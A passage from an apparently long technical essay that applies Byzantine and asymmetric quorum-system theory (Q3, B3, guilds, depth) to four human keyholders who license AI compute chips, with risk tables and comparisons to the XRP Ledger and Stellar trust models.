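### What signatures, timing and a public log can buy

Signatures help because they can prove that the ally equivocated. The lab and the state already have the ally's signature on Y, and the court can show them the ally's signature on X. But signatures are not enough on their own, because Malkhi and Reiter's Q3 condition already assumes signed data, and the court's evidence could arrive after the lab and the state have acted.

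Without signatures, the data-storage methods in Malkhi and Reiter's paper need still more overlap between quorums. No four possible corrupt coalitions may together include everyone, which for thresholds means *n* > 4*f*. People reading the data also have to know the list of these coalitions, and publishing it could show an attacker which combinations would defeat the system. A third kind of quorum system keeps the list from readers, who accept the most common answer, but it needs *n* ≥ 5*f*.

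Q2 is enough if the holders also know the longest time a message can take. Danny Dolev and Ray Strong published a protocol for this case in 1983. Suppose the largest corrupt coalition has two members and every message arrives within a day. The holders take turns as proposer, with one proposer for each numbered decision.

1. On the first day, the proposer signs a proposal and sends it to everyone.
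2. Whenever a holder accepts a version it has not seen before, it adds its own signature and forwards that version to everyone the next day.
3. On each day, holders accept only versions that have at least as many signatures as the number of days so far, including the proposer's.
4. After three days, a holder that has accepted exactly one version adopts it. A holder that has accepted none, or more than one, makes no change.

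A version that arrives on the third day needs three signatures, so at least one honest holder has signed it and sent it to everyone in time. The honest holders therefore end up with the same versions and make the same choice. They then sign the license or update for the chips, but only the version they adopted. Under the wide rule, no corrupt coalition can authorize by itself, so every valid set of signatures includes an honest holder's and must be for that version. The four original holders can therefore avoid conflicts without adding D.

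*From Few to Many Faults* (2025) allows almost half the participants to be corrupt when message delays have a known limit. Honest participants may then split evenly between two options, leaving neither with enough support for a proof, so the paper uses a fallback protocol to finish.

The weakness is that someone could deliberately delay messages past the time limit. Suppose a corrupt ally sends X to the court and Y to the lab and the state, then cuts the court off from both for three days. The court adopts X and the others adopt Y, so the ally can complete a valid signature on each. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) has a category for participants like the court, which follow the protocol while an adversary drops messages they send or receive. The holders could allow a week for each message about a rule update and send couriers if the network failed, but a government fighting a war or suppressing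 a coup might still isolate a court for that long.

*Agentic Architecture* assumes partial synchrony, meaning that messages may be late for an unknown period but eventually arrive on time. Protocols for partial synchrony prevent conflicts during any delay and make decisions once it ends. They need Q3, so the compute keyholders would have to include D.

A trusted public log could replace both the time limit and D. Fitzi and colleagues show that a participant who always follows the protocol can stand in for a broadcast channel by passing each message on to everyone, even if that participant leaks what it reads. The holders would post their signatures to the log, and the first version of decision 17 to collect signatures from an authorized coalition would become final. The chips would accept an update only with the log operator's signature on that entry.

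The log operator would then in effect be another keyholder. It could veto any decision by refusing to record it, and could bring back conflicts by showing different logs to different people. Readers could prove this by comparing their copies, but perhaps only after the chips had installed different rules. Several operators could run the log together, but if messages between them could be late, they would have to satisfy Q3 themselves.

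### Which decisions need a single order

Holders need to agree on one sequence of decisions when one decision can make another invalid. A compute budget is the simplest case, since two grants of 60% are each acceptable alone but together exceed the budget. Rule updates conflict when two versions are proposed for the same place in the sequence, or when one repeals a rule the other depends on.

Replacing a holder is the most dangerous case. If one coalition replaces the ally with one country and another coalition chooses a different country, each coalition then counts quorums from its own list of holders, so a single conflict can lead to many more. As with Malkhi and Reiter's certificates, a corrupt holder could also hide a replacement from others, who would keep accepting the former ally's signature. A quorum from the old list should therefore approve the change as a numbered decision, and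 the new list should apply from the next number.

Quorums guarantee that at most one version of a decision passes, but it's possible that none will. With five holders, the ally and the court might sign X while the lab, the state and D sign Y. All five are honest, but neither version has a quorum, and nobody may sign again for that number. Consensus protocols avoid getting stuck this way by voting in rounds, with strict conditions for changing a vote. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no consensus protocol without randomness can always finish if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant might crash. Practical protocols therefore use random choices or wait for the network to become reliable.

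A license for one chip's one-time nonce needs no common order, because licenses for different nonces have no effect on each other and two licenses for the same nonce grant the same permission. The wide rule therefore works even when the lab and the ally license one chip while the state and the court license another. Designers could keep that rule for routine licenses and require a quorum for budgets, updates and replacements.

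Separate rules would also spread the work better. Malkhi and Reiter measure a system's load by the share of operations that its busiest member handles when the members divide the work as evenly as possible. If {L,A} and {S,C} take turns, each holder signs half of the licenses. With the four quorums that include D, the busiest holders each sign three-quarters. At two billion licenses a day, the rate in the earlier off-switch example, each of them would sign 1.5 billion a day instead of one billion.

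A limit on the total number of licenses makes order matter again, because two pairs could each stay within the limit but together exceed it. Personal quotas let the holders enforce a limit without coordinating. If honest holders each sign at most 30 licenses a day under the wide rule, a corrupt ally that ignores its own quota can sign 30 with each of the other three, so the total can reach 90 but no more. When all four are honest, every license uses two signatures, so the total is at most 60. If the ally refuses to sign, every license needs the court's signature, and only 30 are possible. A firm cap of 90 without a common order therefore leaves at least a third of the cap unused on a normal day.

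## Asymmetric quorum systems for holders who disagree about who is corrupt

The base case fails Q3, so its four holders cannot have a Byzantine quorum system. Adding a second court fixes this, but every holder would still have to accept the same list of suspects. The lab (L) and the state (S) would each have to sign a document that names them as likely conspirators with each other, and the lab's rivals could quote it for years. The ally (A) and the court (C) could hardly agree to leave this suspicion out, since it is the main reason for giving them keys.

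*Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust* (Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues, 2007) made the same objection to shared lists. Two parties may disagree about whether a third is trustworthy, and a single list may force a party to consent to being "completely untrusted". The paper proposed giving each party its own adversary structure. The lab could then state its own fears without endorsing anyone else's fears about the lab.

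The lab would still see its name on other holders' lists. Damgård and colleagues assume that all the lists are public, because the protocols use them. They don't consider this a problem, since parties who wanted one shared list would also have to discuss their suspicions openly. A company or government would probably find it easier to accept an accusation in someone else's document than in one it had signed.

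### Why merging the lists can fail

Damgård and colleagues show that separate lists can work even when no system could withstand every coalition on any of them. In their smallest example, the first of three parties distrusts the second, the second distrusts the third, and the third distrusts the first. With separate lists, they can compute together securely without a broadcast channel. They cannot do so if the lists are merged, because any one of the three might then be corrupt.

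This is possible because separate lists give a weaker guarantee. A system built for the merged list protects every honest party against every coalition on it. With separate lists, an honest party is protected only if the coalition that turns out to be corrupt was on its own list. If the second party is corrupt, the first is protected because it listed the second, but the third has no guarantee because it did not.

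A larger, more extreme example in the same paper has 3*T* parties, each of which fears certain groups of *T*, and no group of *T* is on more than one party's list. The parties first try to agree on public keys. If exactly *T* of them are corrupt, this may fail, but then all the honest parties know that it failed. Each one finishes the calculation alone, using its own data and default values for everyone else's. At most one honest party had foreseen the corrupt group, so no two protected parties can get conflicting answers. This meets the definition of security, but keyholders who each calculated a separate total for the compute budget would not consider that an agreement.

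### When separate lists help

Damgård and colleagues assumed a known limit on how long a message can take. Under that assumption, separate lists have no advantage over a merged list if the parties already have a broadcast channel or know one another's public keys. In either case, verifiable secret sharing and multi-party computation against parties who deviate from the protocol are possible with separate lists exactly when the merged list satisfies Q2.

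The proof uses coin flipping. Suppose the merged list fails Q2, so that a coalition feared by one party and a coalition feared by another together include everyone. Each party trusts itself, so each must belong to the coalition that the other fears. Two people who distrust each other could then divide the parties between them, run the protocol and use the result to flip a fair coin over the telephone. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible.

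Compute keyholders would know one another's public keys, and the base case satisfies Q2. If they could rely on messages arriving on time, they might as well merge their lists. Separate lists can help them when someone might delay messages beyond any limit they had planned for.

In 2019, Cachin and Tackmann extended the idea to this harder setting by removing the time limit and defining quorums for holders with separate lists. They did this partly to explain cryptocurrency networks whose members choose whom to trust. Zanolini's doctoral thesis, *Asymmetric Trust in Distributed Systems* (2023), presented the first protocol for reaching consensus in this model without a time limit. Cachin, Tackmann, Zanolini and Orestis Alpos then consolidated the work in a 2024 journal paper that covers storage and consensus.

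### Quorums for each holder

In an asymmetric fail-prone system, every holder has its own list of the largest coalitions that it thinks might be corrupt together. As before, a coalition on the list brings all its smaller parts with it. Every holder also has its own quorums. Write Bᵢ for any coalition on holder i's list, Bⱼ for any on holder j's list, and Bᵢⱼ for any that is on both. The quorums have to meet two requirements:

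- Consistency: for any quorum Qᵢ of holder i and any quorum Qⱼ of holder j, no coalition on both holders' lists contains the whole overlap. In symbols, Qᵢ ∩ Qⱼ ⊄ Bᵢⱼ.
- Availability: for every coalition Bᵢ on its list, holder i has a quorum with no members in Bᵢ.

Consistency also applies when i and j are the same holder. Cachin and Tackmann describe it in words as a shared member whom both holders assume to be honest, but their formula requires less. Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, come closer to the formula by saying that at least one of the two must trust the shared member. The difference matters below, where the lab's and the court's quorums overlap only in the ally, whom the lab fears and the court trusts.

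Whether such quorums exist depends on a condition called B3. It requires that, for every two holders i and j, a coalition from each one's list and a coalition on both lists never include everyone:

Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ ∪ Bᵢⱼ ≠ the set of all holders.

If all the holders have the same list, B3 is the same as Q3. Damgård and colleagues introduced B3 for broadcast, and Cachin and Tackmann proved that an asymmetric quorum system exists exactly when B3 holds.

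The proof adapts the one for Q3 to two holders' lists. If B3 holds, let each holder's quorums be the complements of the largest coalitions on its list. This gives availability. A quorum that leaves out Bᵢ and one that leaves out Bⱼ overlap in everyone outside both coalitions. If some Bᵢⱼ contained that overlap, the three coalitions would together include everyone, which B3 rules out, so the quorums are consistent.

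If B3 fails, some Bᵢ, Bⱼ and Bᵢⱼ together include everyone. Availability gives holder i a quorum with no members in Bᵢ, and holder j one with no members in Bⱼ. These two quorums can overlap only inside Bᵢⱼ, which both holders fear could be corrupt, so consistency fails.

Holders whose separate lists pass B3 can always find one licensing rule for the chips that is safe and available against every coalition that any of them fears. This result is a new derivation. The empty coalition is on every list, so B3 implies that a coalition from one list and a coalition from another never include everyone. The merged list therefore satisfies Q2, which guarantees that such a rule exists.

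### The four holders' lists

Suppose the lab and the state each think that any one of the other holders might be corrupt, but see no reason to expect two of them to conspire. The ally and the court trust each other and fear only the lab and the state acting together. Each holder's quorums are the complements of the sets of holders it thinks might be corrupt.

| Holder | Largest coalitions it fears | Its quorums |
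|---|---|---|
| Lab (L) | {S}, {A}, {C} | {L,A,C}, {L,S,C}, {L,S,A} |
| State (S) | {L}, {A}, {C} | {S,A,C}, {L,S,C}, {L,S,A} |
| Ally (A) | {L,S} | {A,C} |
| Court (C) | {L,S} | {A,C} |

No holder appears on its own list, so none has to sign a statement against itself.

B3 compares holders in pairs, including each holder with itself, so four holders give ten comparisons. The last column shows the largest groups that the three coalitions can form together.

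| Holders compared | Largest coalitions on both lists | The most that three coalitions can include |
|---|---|---|
| L with itself | {S}, {A}, {C} | {S,A,C} |
| S with itself | {L}, {A}, {C} | {L,A,C} |
| L with S | {A}, {C} | Any three holders |
| L with A, L with C | {S} | {L,S,A} or {L,S,C} |
| S with A, S with C | {L} | {L,S,A} or {L,S,C} |
| A with C, A with itself, C with itself | {L,S} | {L,S} |

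Someone is always left out, so B3 holds and the quorums in the first table are consistent. Merging the lists gives {L,S}, {A} and {C}, with {L} and {S} contained in {L,S}. This is the base case, which fails Q3, so the four holders can have quorums only if they keep their lists separate.

### Wise holders, naive holders and guilds

Cachin and Tackmann call an honest holder wise if the coalition that is actually corrupt was on its list, and naive if it was not. (Damgård and colleagues use "foreseeing" instead of "wise".) Only an outside observer could tell which holders are wise and which are naive. With one shared list, either all honest holders are wise or all are naive.

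A guild is a set of wise holders that contains a quorum for each of its members. Its members can therefore reach decisions without help from anyone who is corrupt or naive. The union of two guilds is also a guild, so if any guild exists, there is a single largest one.

| Corrupt holders | Wise | Naive | Largest guild |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L, S, A, C | None | {L,S,A,C} |
| L | S, A, C | None | {S,A,C} |
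| S | L, A, C | None | {L,A,C} |
| L and S | A, C | None | {A,C} |
| A | L, S | C | None |
| C | L, S | A | None |
| Any other pair, or any three | None | All who are honest | None |

If the lab and the state collude, the ally and the court are both wise, because each had allowed for that collusion. {A,C} is a quorum for each of them, so they form a guild. The lab and the state can delay messages or send conflicting ones, but the ally and the court can still reach the same decision without them.

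If only the ally is corrupt, the lab and the state are wise because each listed {A}, and the court is naive because it did not. Every quorum for the lab or the state has three members, and any that leaves out the ally includes the court. No set of wise holders contains such a quorum, so there is no guild.

The ally can then stop decisions by refusing. The court's only quorum is {A,C}, so the court will wait indefinitely for the ally's answer. The lab and the state could use {L,S,C}, but they will wait too if the protocol requires the court to hear from its own quorum before taking its next step.

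The ally can also cause a conflict by agreeing to version X of an update with the court and to version Y with the lab and the state. The court treats X as final because {A,C} is a quorum for it. The lab and the state treat Y as final because {L,S,A} is a quorum for both of them. The two quorums overlap only in the ally, which consistency permits because the court doesn't fear the ally. The two wise holders, the lab and the state, agree with each other, but the court has a different version even though it followed every rule.

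The natural remedy is for the court to add {A} to its list, but this makes the lists incompatible. The court fears {L,S}, the lab fears {C}, and both fear {A}, so the three coalitions together include everyone and B3 fails. The same happens between the court and the state. To restore B3, the lab and the state would each have to stop suspecting either the ally or the court. The original lists therefore satisfy B3 partly because the court is naive about the ally.

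### What the separate lists cost

The illustrative figures from the earlier probability test give an idea of the downside. Suppose the chips use the narrow rule, under which every update needs a signature from the ally or the court. An honest holder signs an update only after one of its own quorums has agreed to it.

When the ally and the court are both honest, neither signs a version unless {A,C} has agreed to it, so the chips can receive only one version. If either is corrupt, it can produce two versions, as in the example above, or block every update by refusing. Each has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, so the risk of conflict and the risk of deadlock are both

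1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%.

| Arrangement | Chance that corrupt holders can cause a conflict | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule without quorums | 23.8% | 5.1% |
| Narrow rule with each holder's own quorums | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Four quorums with a second court | 4.2% | 8.4% |

The separate lists remove the conflicts that the lab and the state could cause by themselves, but they give the ally and the court each an effective veto and make deadlock almost four times as likely. On these figures, a second court does better in both columns. The case for separate lists is that the holders might accept them, whereas the lab might never sign a shared list that includes {L,S}.

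*Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) reports that consistency and availability alone are not enough for reliable broadcast or consensus when holders have separate lists. The protocols in the 2024 journal paper therefore also assume that a guild exists. Amores-Sesar and colleagues argue that this assumption is stronger than necessary.

### How much protection a naive holder gets

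A naive holder is honest but wrong about who is corrupt, like the court in the case above that misjudged a friendly government. Damgård and colleagues define four levels of protection for naive parties, and wise parties keep full protection at every level.

| Level | Its input counts as it gave it | It receives the correct result | Its data stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | No | No | No |
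| Semi-relaxed | Yes | No | No |
| Strong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" here means that the protocol gives no guarantee, though it may still work correctly. When holders vote on a compute budget, the semi-relaxed level ensures that a naive court's vote counts as cast, even if the court then receives a false result. The strict level would protect honest parties no matter how many others were corrupt, which is impossible for most tasks with several parties.

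When there is a time limit on messages but no shared public keys, semi-relaxed broadcast is possible if and only if B3 holds. It guarantees that every wise recipient gets an honest sender's message, even if the sender is naive. Some lists that fail B3 still allow relaxed broadcast, but an example from Damgård and colleagues shows that this can guarantee very little. Of three parties, the first and second each believe that either of the other two, but not both, could be corrupt, and the third assumes that everyone is honest. To broadcast, the third party sends its message to the first, who passes it on to the second. A corrupt first party can replace the message with any other. The definition of relaxed broadcast allows this because the third party expected no corruption and is therefore naive.

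A court could hardly agree to a constitution for compute under which its vote may be altered if it trusted the wrong ally. The semi-relaxed level looks like the minimum a public institution could accept, so designers have a reason to insist on B3 even where a weaker condition would be enough.

### Agreeing on compatible lists

Separate lists let the holders disagree, but only within the limits of B3. As Zanolini notes, the participants need to know the full membership and make their assumptions compatible before they start. Senn and Cachin call this a Catch-22, because participants need compatible assumptions to cooperate safely but have to cooperate to find them. The problem is serious for an open network of strangers, but four keyholders could meet in person and check ten comparisons by hand.

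The holders would still have to bargain, and under B3 any of them could block the arrangement by publishing one alarming suspicion and refusing to withdraw it. For example, if the lab added {A,C} to its list, that coalition and the ally's {L,S} would together include every holder, and no quorums would exist. Nobody could prove that the lab's suspicion was insincere. The negotiators could ask for evidence about appointments, contracts and budgets, as they would for a shared list.

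Senn and Cachin avoid the bargaining by offering a fixed set of lists designed to be compatible. They describe each participant by attributes such as location or operating system, and arrange the participants in a grid with exactly one for each combination of attribute values. Each participant then chooses the attribute that it thinks best predicts which participants will fail together. Its list allows for many failures among participants that share a value of that attribute, and fewer elsewhere.

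For compute, the attributes might be the holder's country and type of institution. One holder could worry mostly about a whole country falling under one leader, and another about labs everywhere acting in their common interest. But an attribute is useful in this design only if it takes at least four values, so two attributes need at least sixteen holders. The design would therefore suit an international body better than the four holders here.

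Compatible lists also don't guarantee that existing software will work with them. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust (Extended Version)* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt a standard "gather" protocol, in which participants exchange what they have received over three rounds and all end up with a large set of values in common. It keeps the three rounds but replaces the usual thresholds with each participant's own quorums. For one quorum system constructed in the paper, the participants no longer shared such a set, so the paper's new protocol adds further exchanges to restore it. Engineers who gave keyholders separate lists would have to recheck every protocol.

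### Relying on a misinformed holder

Shared storage is a simpler task, and Cachin and Tackmann could use Malkhi and Reiter's protocol for it with each participant's own quorums. A writer signs and numbers a value, sends it to everyone, and finishes when one of its quorums has confirmed receipt. A reader asks everyone for the latest value, waits for answers from one of its quorums, and takes the value with the highest number. Every honest participant answers immediately, whatever its own list contains, so wise readers and writers can finish without a guild.

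If the writer and reader are both wise, the reader gets the latest value because their quorums share at least one honest participant, which received the new value and passes it on. Cachin and Tackmann use an example with five participants to show what can happen if the writer is naive.

| Participant | Largest coalitions it fears |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | Any one of the others |
| 3 | One of 1 and 2, together with one of 4 and 5 |
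| 5 | 2 and 4 together |

These lists satisfy B3. Participants 2 and 4 are in fact corrupt. Participants 3 and 5 are wise because they allowed for this, but participant 1 is naive because it expected at most one corrupt participant.

1. Everyone has stored an old value, x. Participant 1 writes a new value, u.
2. Participants 1, 2, 4 and 5 confirm it. The message to participant 3 is late. Participant 1 needs itself and any three others, so it considers the new value safely stored.
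3. Participant 3 asks for the latest value. Its quorums consist of itself, one of 1 and 2, and one of 4 and 5, so it accepts answers from 2, 3 and 4.
4. Participant 3 still has x. The corrupt participants 2 and 4 received u but answer with x, which carries a genuine signature from earlier.
5. Participant 3 concludes that x is current.

The writer's quorum and the reader's quorum overlap only in participants 2 and 4, and both are lying. Participant 3 had named this pair as possible conspirators but still got the wrong answer, because it relied on a writer that had not named them. The signatures prevent the liars from inventing a value, but not from repeating an old one. The same failure can happen in reverse if participant 3 writes a value that only 2, 3 and 4 confirm. Participant 1 can then read from 1, 2, 4 and 5 and get the old value.

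The same failure can occur among the four keyholders. Suppose the ally is corrupt and the court issues a notice withdrawing a former holder's key. The ally confirms the notice, which completes the court's quorum, {A,C}, so the court considers the matter settled before its messages reach the lab and the state. The lab then checks whether the key is valid and collects answers from itself, the state and the ally, which form one of its quorums. The lab and the state have not yet seen the notice, and the ally hides it. The lab therefore keeps accepting the withdrawn key, even though it already suspected the ally.

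The court could reduce this risk by waiting for the lab or the state to confirm the notice before relying on it. But it can't require that confirmation, because its own list includes the possibility that both are corrupt and never answer.

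## What holders with different trust assumptions can agree on

When only the ally (A) is corrupt, the lab (L) and the state (S) have both allowed for it, but they still depend on the court (C), which has not. A wise holder therefore also needs wise partners, and those partners need wise partners of their own. In *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust*, Amores-Sesar and colleagues measure this with a number called depth:

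- Every honest holder has depth 0.
- An honest holder has depth 1 if it has a quorum whose members are all honest.
- For any higher number *d*, an honest holder has depth *d* if it has a quorum whose members all have depth at least *d* − 1.

A holder that meets the condition for every *d* has infinite depth. Naive holders have depth 0, wise holders have depth at least 1, and guild members have infinite depth.

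The four holders' separate lists give the depths below. As before, a quorum for the lab or the state consists of that holder and any two others. The ally and the court each have only one quorum, {A,C}.

| Corrupt holders | Lab | State | Ally | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| L | Corrupt | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| S | Infinite | Corrupt | Infinite | Infinite |
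| L and S | Corrupt | Corrupt | Infinite | Infinite |
| A | 1 | 1 | Corrupt | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | Corrupt |
| Any other pair, or any three | 0 if honest | 0 if honest | 0 if honest | 0 if honest |

If only the ally is corrupt, {L,S,C} is an honest quorum for the lab, so the lab has depth 1. It cannot have depth 2, because the court has depth 0 and all the lab's other quorums include the ally.

### Three kinds of agreement

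The depth that holders need depends on what they want to agree on. The easiest task is consistent broadcast, in which one holder makes an announcement and no two wise holders accept different versions of it. In Cachin and Tackmann's simple protocol, the sender sends its message to everyone, and each honest holder repeats to everyone else the first version it receives. A holder accepts a version once every member of one of its quorums has repeated it.

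Some holders may never accept anything. Suppose a corrupt ally announces how much compute its own researchers will use. It tells the lab and the state 40% and the court 60%, then repeats "40%" to the lab only. The lab has heard 40% from itself, the state and the ally, which is a quorum, so it accepts. The state has heard 40% only from itself and the lab, so it keeps waiting. Consistent broadcast allows this because the two wise holders have not accepted different figures.

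Reliable broadcast also guarantees that if one sufficiently deep holder accepts a message, all the others do too. Holders would want this guarantee for a notice that withdraws a key, because anyone who never accepted the notice would keep honouring the key. Consensus is harder because several holders may make rival proposals, and the group has to settle on one and eventually finish. Compute budgets, rule updates and holder replacements need consensus because two valid decisions could conflict.

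| Task | Example | Lowest depth with a known protocol | Lowest depth not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent broadcast | One holder announces its own use of compute | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable broadcast | Withdrawing a key | 3 | 2 |
| Consensus | Choosing between two rule updates | 10 | 2 |

Amores-Sesar and colleagues' proof that reliable broadcast is impossible at depth 1 covers only protocols that have to work for any compatible lists, use no digital signatures, and have participants react only to the sender and to members of their own quorums. Compute keyholders could sign their messages. In the example, the lab could then forward the signed copies of "40%" to the state, which would have a complete quorum and could accept. A protocol designed for these four lists might therefore do better than the general bound.

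### Replacing the guild with depth

Amores-Sesar and colleagues show that requiring a guild, as earlier protocols did, defeats the purpose of having separate lists. For every guild that could arise, the holders can list the coalition of everyone outside it, and the resulting shared list satisfies Q3. Whenever a guild exists, the corrupt holders all belong to a coalition on that list, so adopting it gives naive holders a correct assumption without disadvantaging wise ones.

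The new protocols require a certain depth instead of a guild. In reliable broadcast, every honest holder repeats the sender's message. A holder with depth 1 then receives it from an entire quorum and sends a confirmation. A holder with depth 2 receives confirmations from an entire quorum. Each wait for a quorum requires one more level of depth. A third level ensures that if one holder at that level accepts, the others do too.

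Consensus needs many more of these steps. The holders first vote in stages, and each holder that finishes gets a provisional answer with a grade for how firm it is. This takes depth 8. They then reveal a shared random bit, called a common coin, which takes depth 9. A holder finalizes its answer if the answer has the highest grade and matches the coin, and otherwise goes on to another round. The paper's theorem requires depth 10, although its conclusion gives 9. A trusted dealer must also prepare the coins in advance and share them among the members of every quorum.

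These weaker requirements help only if there are enough holders. Fewer holders qualify at each higher depth until the group stops shrinking, and any who remain form a guild. A holder can therefore have a finite depth of *d* only if the system has at least *d* + 1 honest holders, including that holder. This bound is a new derivation from the definition. With ten or fewer honest holders, anyone with depth 10 already belongs to a guild, so the new consensus protocol helps in no additional cases. With four holders, reliable broadcast at depth 3 also helps in no additional cases, because a finite depth of 3 would require all four to be honest, and then all four would have infinite depth.

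### Turning separate lists into one shared rule

For larger groups, depth 2 or 3 might still be possible without a guild. In *Symmetry all the way down*, a preprint from July 2026, Amores-Sesar and colleagues ask whether separate lists have any advantage in those cases. They give an algorithm that turns the holders' separate quorums into one shared set of quorums:

1. Take any quorum of any holder.
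2. Replace each member with one of that member's own quorums.
3. Combine the replacements into one coalition, which becomes a shared quorum.
4. Repeat this for every quorum and every possible choice of replacements.

The shared quorums satisfy consistency and availability whenever at least one holder has a depth of 2 or more. Reliable broadcast and consensus need a depth of at least 2, so separate lists never make them possible where the shared quorums couldn't. Separate lists do tolerate some additional corrupt coalitions, but in those cases no honest holder has a depth above 1.

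To prove consistency, suppose some holder has depth 2, so it has a quorum G whose members are all wise. Take any two shared quorums, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the original quorums that the algorithm expanded into them.

1. Any two of the original quorums overlap, so Q₁ shares some member *m* with G, and Q₂ shares some member *n* with G.
2. The algorithm replaced *m* with one of its own quorums, so the first shared quorum contains a quorum of *m*. In the same way, the second contains a quorum of *n*.
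3. Because *m* and *n* are both wise, the coalition that is actually corrupt is on both their lists. Consistency between their lists then guarantees that these two quorums have an honest holder in common.
4. The two shared quorums therefore also have an honest holder in common.

Availability is easier to prove. Each member of G is wise, so it has a quorum with no corrupt members. Replacing every member of G with such a quorum produces a shared quorum with no corrupt members.

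No algorithm can do the same for depth 1. The paper's counterexample has three holders who distrust one another in a circle, as in the smallest example from Damgård and colleagues. Whichever holder is corrupt, one of the others still has depth 1. A shared system that covered all these cases would have to work with any one of the three holders corrupt, which Q3 rules out.

The theorem assumes that the separate lists satisfy B3. To run the algorithm, the holders also have to know one another's quorums. If they keep their lists private, suitable shared quorums still exist, but nobody has shown how to find them. A corrupt holder could lie about its list, or report different lists to different holders. Compute keyholders could avoid this problem by publishing their lists in the agreement that creates the keys.

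Listing every shared quorum could take too long for a large group, but checking a given set of signatures is quick. The software first discards every signer who has no quorum of their own among the signers. It then checks whether the remaining signers include any holder's quorum. For *n* holders, this takes at most 2*n* of the checks that software for separate lists would already perform.

### The shared rule for the four holders

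Applying the algorithm to the lab, the state, the ally and the court gives four different shared quorums. This result is a new derivation.

| Starting quorum | Shared quorums it produces |
|---|---|
| {A,C} | {A,C} |
| {L,A,C} | {L,A,C} and all four holders |
| {S,A,C} | {S,A,C} and all four holders |
| {L,S,A} | All four holders |
| {L,S,C} | All four holders |

Each quorum of the lab or the state includes at least one of the ally and the court, and each of those two requires the other, so every shared quorum contains both. For example, {L,S,C} includes the court, and replacing the court with {A,C} adds the ally. {A,C} is also enough on its own, so for consensus the holders' disagreement reduces to a rule that the ally and the court decide together.

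The shared rule tolerates corruption of the lab, the state or both. It doesn't tolerate a corrupt ally or a corrupt court, but in both cases no honest holder has a depth above 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee consensus with separate lists either.

Even so, the holders are better off using the shared rule. Under the earlier illustrative probabilities, separate quorums carry a 19% risk of conflict. If every update instead needs signatures from both the ally and the court, updates can conflict only if both are corrupt, so the risk falls to 0.1² = 1%. The risk of deadlock stays at 19%.

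The lab and the state would probably object to a rule under which their signatures never matter. They could find the cause in the lists and ask the court to change its assumptions. Suppose the court stops worrying that the lab and the state will conspire and instead fears any one of the other three holders, while the ally keeps its old list. B3 still holds, and the algorithm now produces the rule "the court and any two of the other three".

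| Rule for updates | Chance that corrupt holders can cause a conflict | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule with each holder's own quorums | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| The ally and the court | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| The court and any two others | 3.1% | 16.9% |

The new rule gives the lab and the state some influence and slightly reduces the risk of deadlock. However, the two could now block every update by refusing together, which the ally still fears.

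Separate lists could therefore be most useful during negotiations. Each holder would write down its suspicions, the algorithm would compute the shared rule they imply, and the holders would bargain over that rule. They would then use it for budgets, rule updates and replacements, which require agreement. This is an inference from the theorems, which are not about AI compute.

Licenses that can't conflict may not need a shared rule. Each holder could announce how it will use its own quota through consistent broadcast, which works at depth 1. Amores-Sesar and colleagues note that several systems already use consistent broadcast without consensus. A naive holder could still accept a false announcement, as the court did when it trusted a corrupt ally, so this approach would suit small quotas better than large ones.

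### Overlapping trust lists in the XRP Ledger

The XRP Ledger, a payment network launched in 2012, lets participants choose whom to trust. Each server has a Unique Node List of validators, the machines whose votes it counts, and treats a new version of the ledger as final when 80% of them have approved it. If two servers' lists overlap too little, the servers could accept different versions, and someone might spend the same money twice.

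The original 2014 white paper put the required overlap at 20%, and Armknecht and colleagues raised it to more than 40% in 2015. *Analysis of the XRP Ledger Consensus Protocol* (Chase and MacBrough, 2018) raised it to more than 90%. Chase and MacBrough both worked at Ripple, the company most closely associated with the network.

To see where the higher figures come from, suppose two lists of 100 validators share *s* validators, and 80 validators on the first list approve version X.

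1. At most 100 − *s* of those 80 are missing from the second list, so at least *s* − 20 shared validators approved X.
2. If nobody votes for two versions, the second server can receive at most 120 − *s* votes for a rival version Y. This is below 80 only if *s* is more than 40.
3. If 20 of the shared validators are corrupt, they can vote for X with one server and Y with the other. The second server can then receive up to 140 − *s* votes for Y, so *s* must be more than 60.
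4. Honest validators might also abandon X in a later round. To prevent this, more than half of the second list must consist of honest validators that approved X. There may be only *s* − 40 of them, so *s* must be more than 90.

The 2014 white paper assumed that honest servers would notice in time if a validator voted for two versions. Chase and MacBrough rejected this assumption because a network failure could keep the contradictory messages apart. They also described a planned replacement protocol, Cobalt, that would need an overlap of only 60%.

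Even an overlap of more than 90% does not guarantee that the network keeps running. *Security Analysis of Ripple Consensus* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Mićić, 2020) describes Chase and MacBrough's example of a network with 102 validators and no faults. The lists overlap by 99%, but the network stops and someone has to restart it by hand. According to Cachin and Tackmann, a more general version of the example shows that the protocol can get stuck unless all the lists are identical.

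Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Mićić reconstructed the protocol from its source code and found that a single corrupt validator could stop progress even when every server used the same list. Chase and MacBrough had concluded that the network, as it was then set up, could not get stuck, but their guarantee of progress assumed that all validators would eventually work correctly. The failures in these papers are constructed examples, not observed outages.

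In practice, many servers probably use the same lists. The default settings combine a list from the XRP Ledger Foundation with one from Ripple, according to the network's documentation, *Unique Node List (UNL)*. The foundation's list had 35 validators in June 2025, according to Mutuma's *XRP Ledger Foundation Updates UNL, Adds Anodos Finance* (2025). In December the foundation removed a validator that had stopped responding and said it would add a replacement later, according to U.Today's *XRP Gets UNL Update, What Changed?* (2025).

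Under Chase and MacBrough's formula, two lists of 35 validators would have to share at least 32. A server's owner may choose any list, but it can safely differ from another owner's list by only three validators. An owner who keeps the default settings leaves the choice of list to the two publishers.

### Stellar and its halt in 2019

Stellar, a payment network that grew out of Ripple's design, allows more complicated trust choices. Each participating computer, or node, lists several groups of nodes, called slices, and treats a statement as agreed when every member of any one slice agrees to it. A quorum is a set of nodes that contains at least one slice from each member's list.

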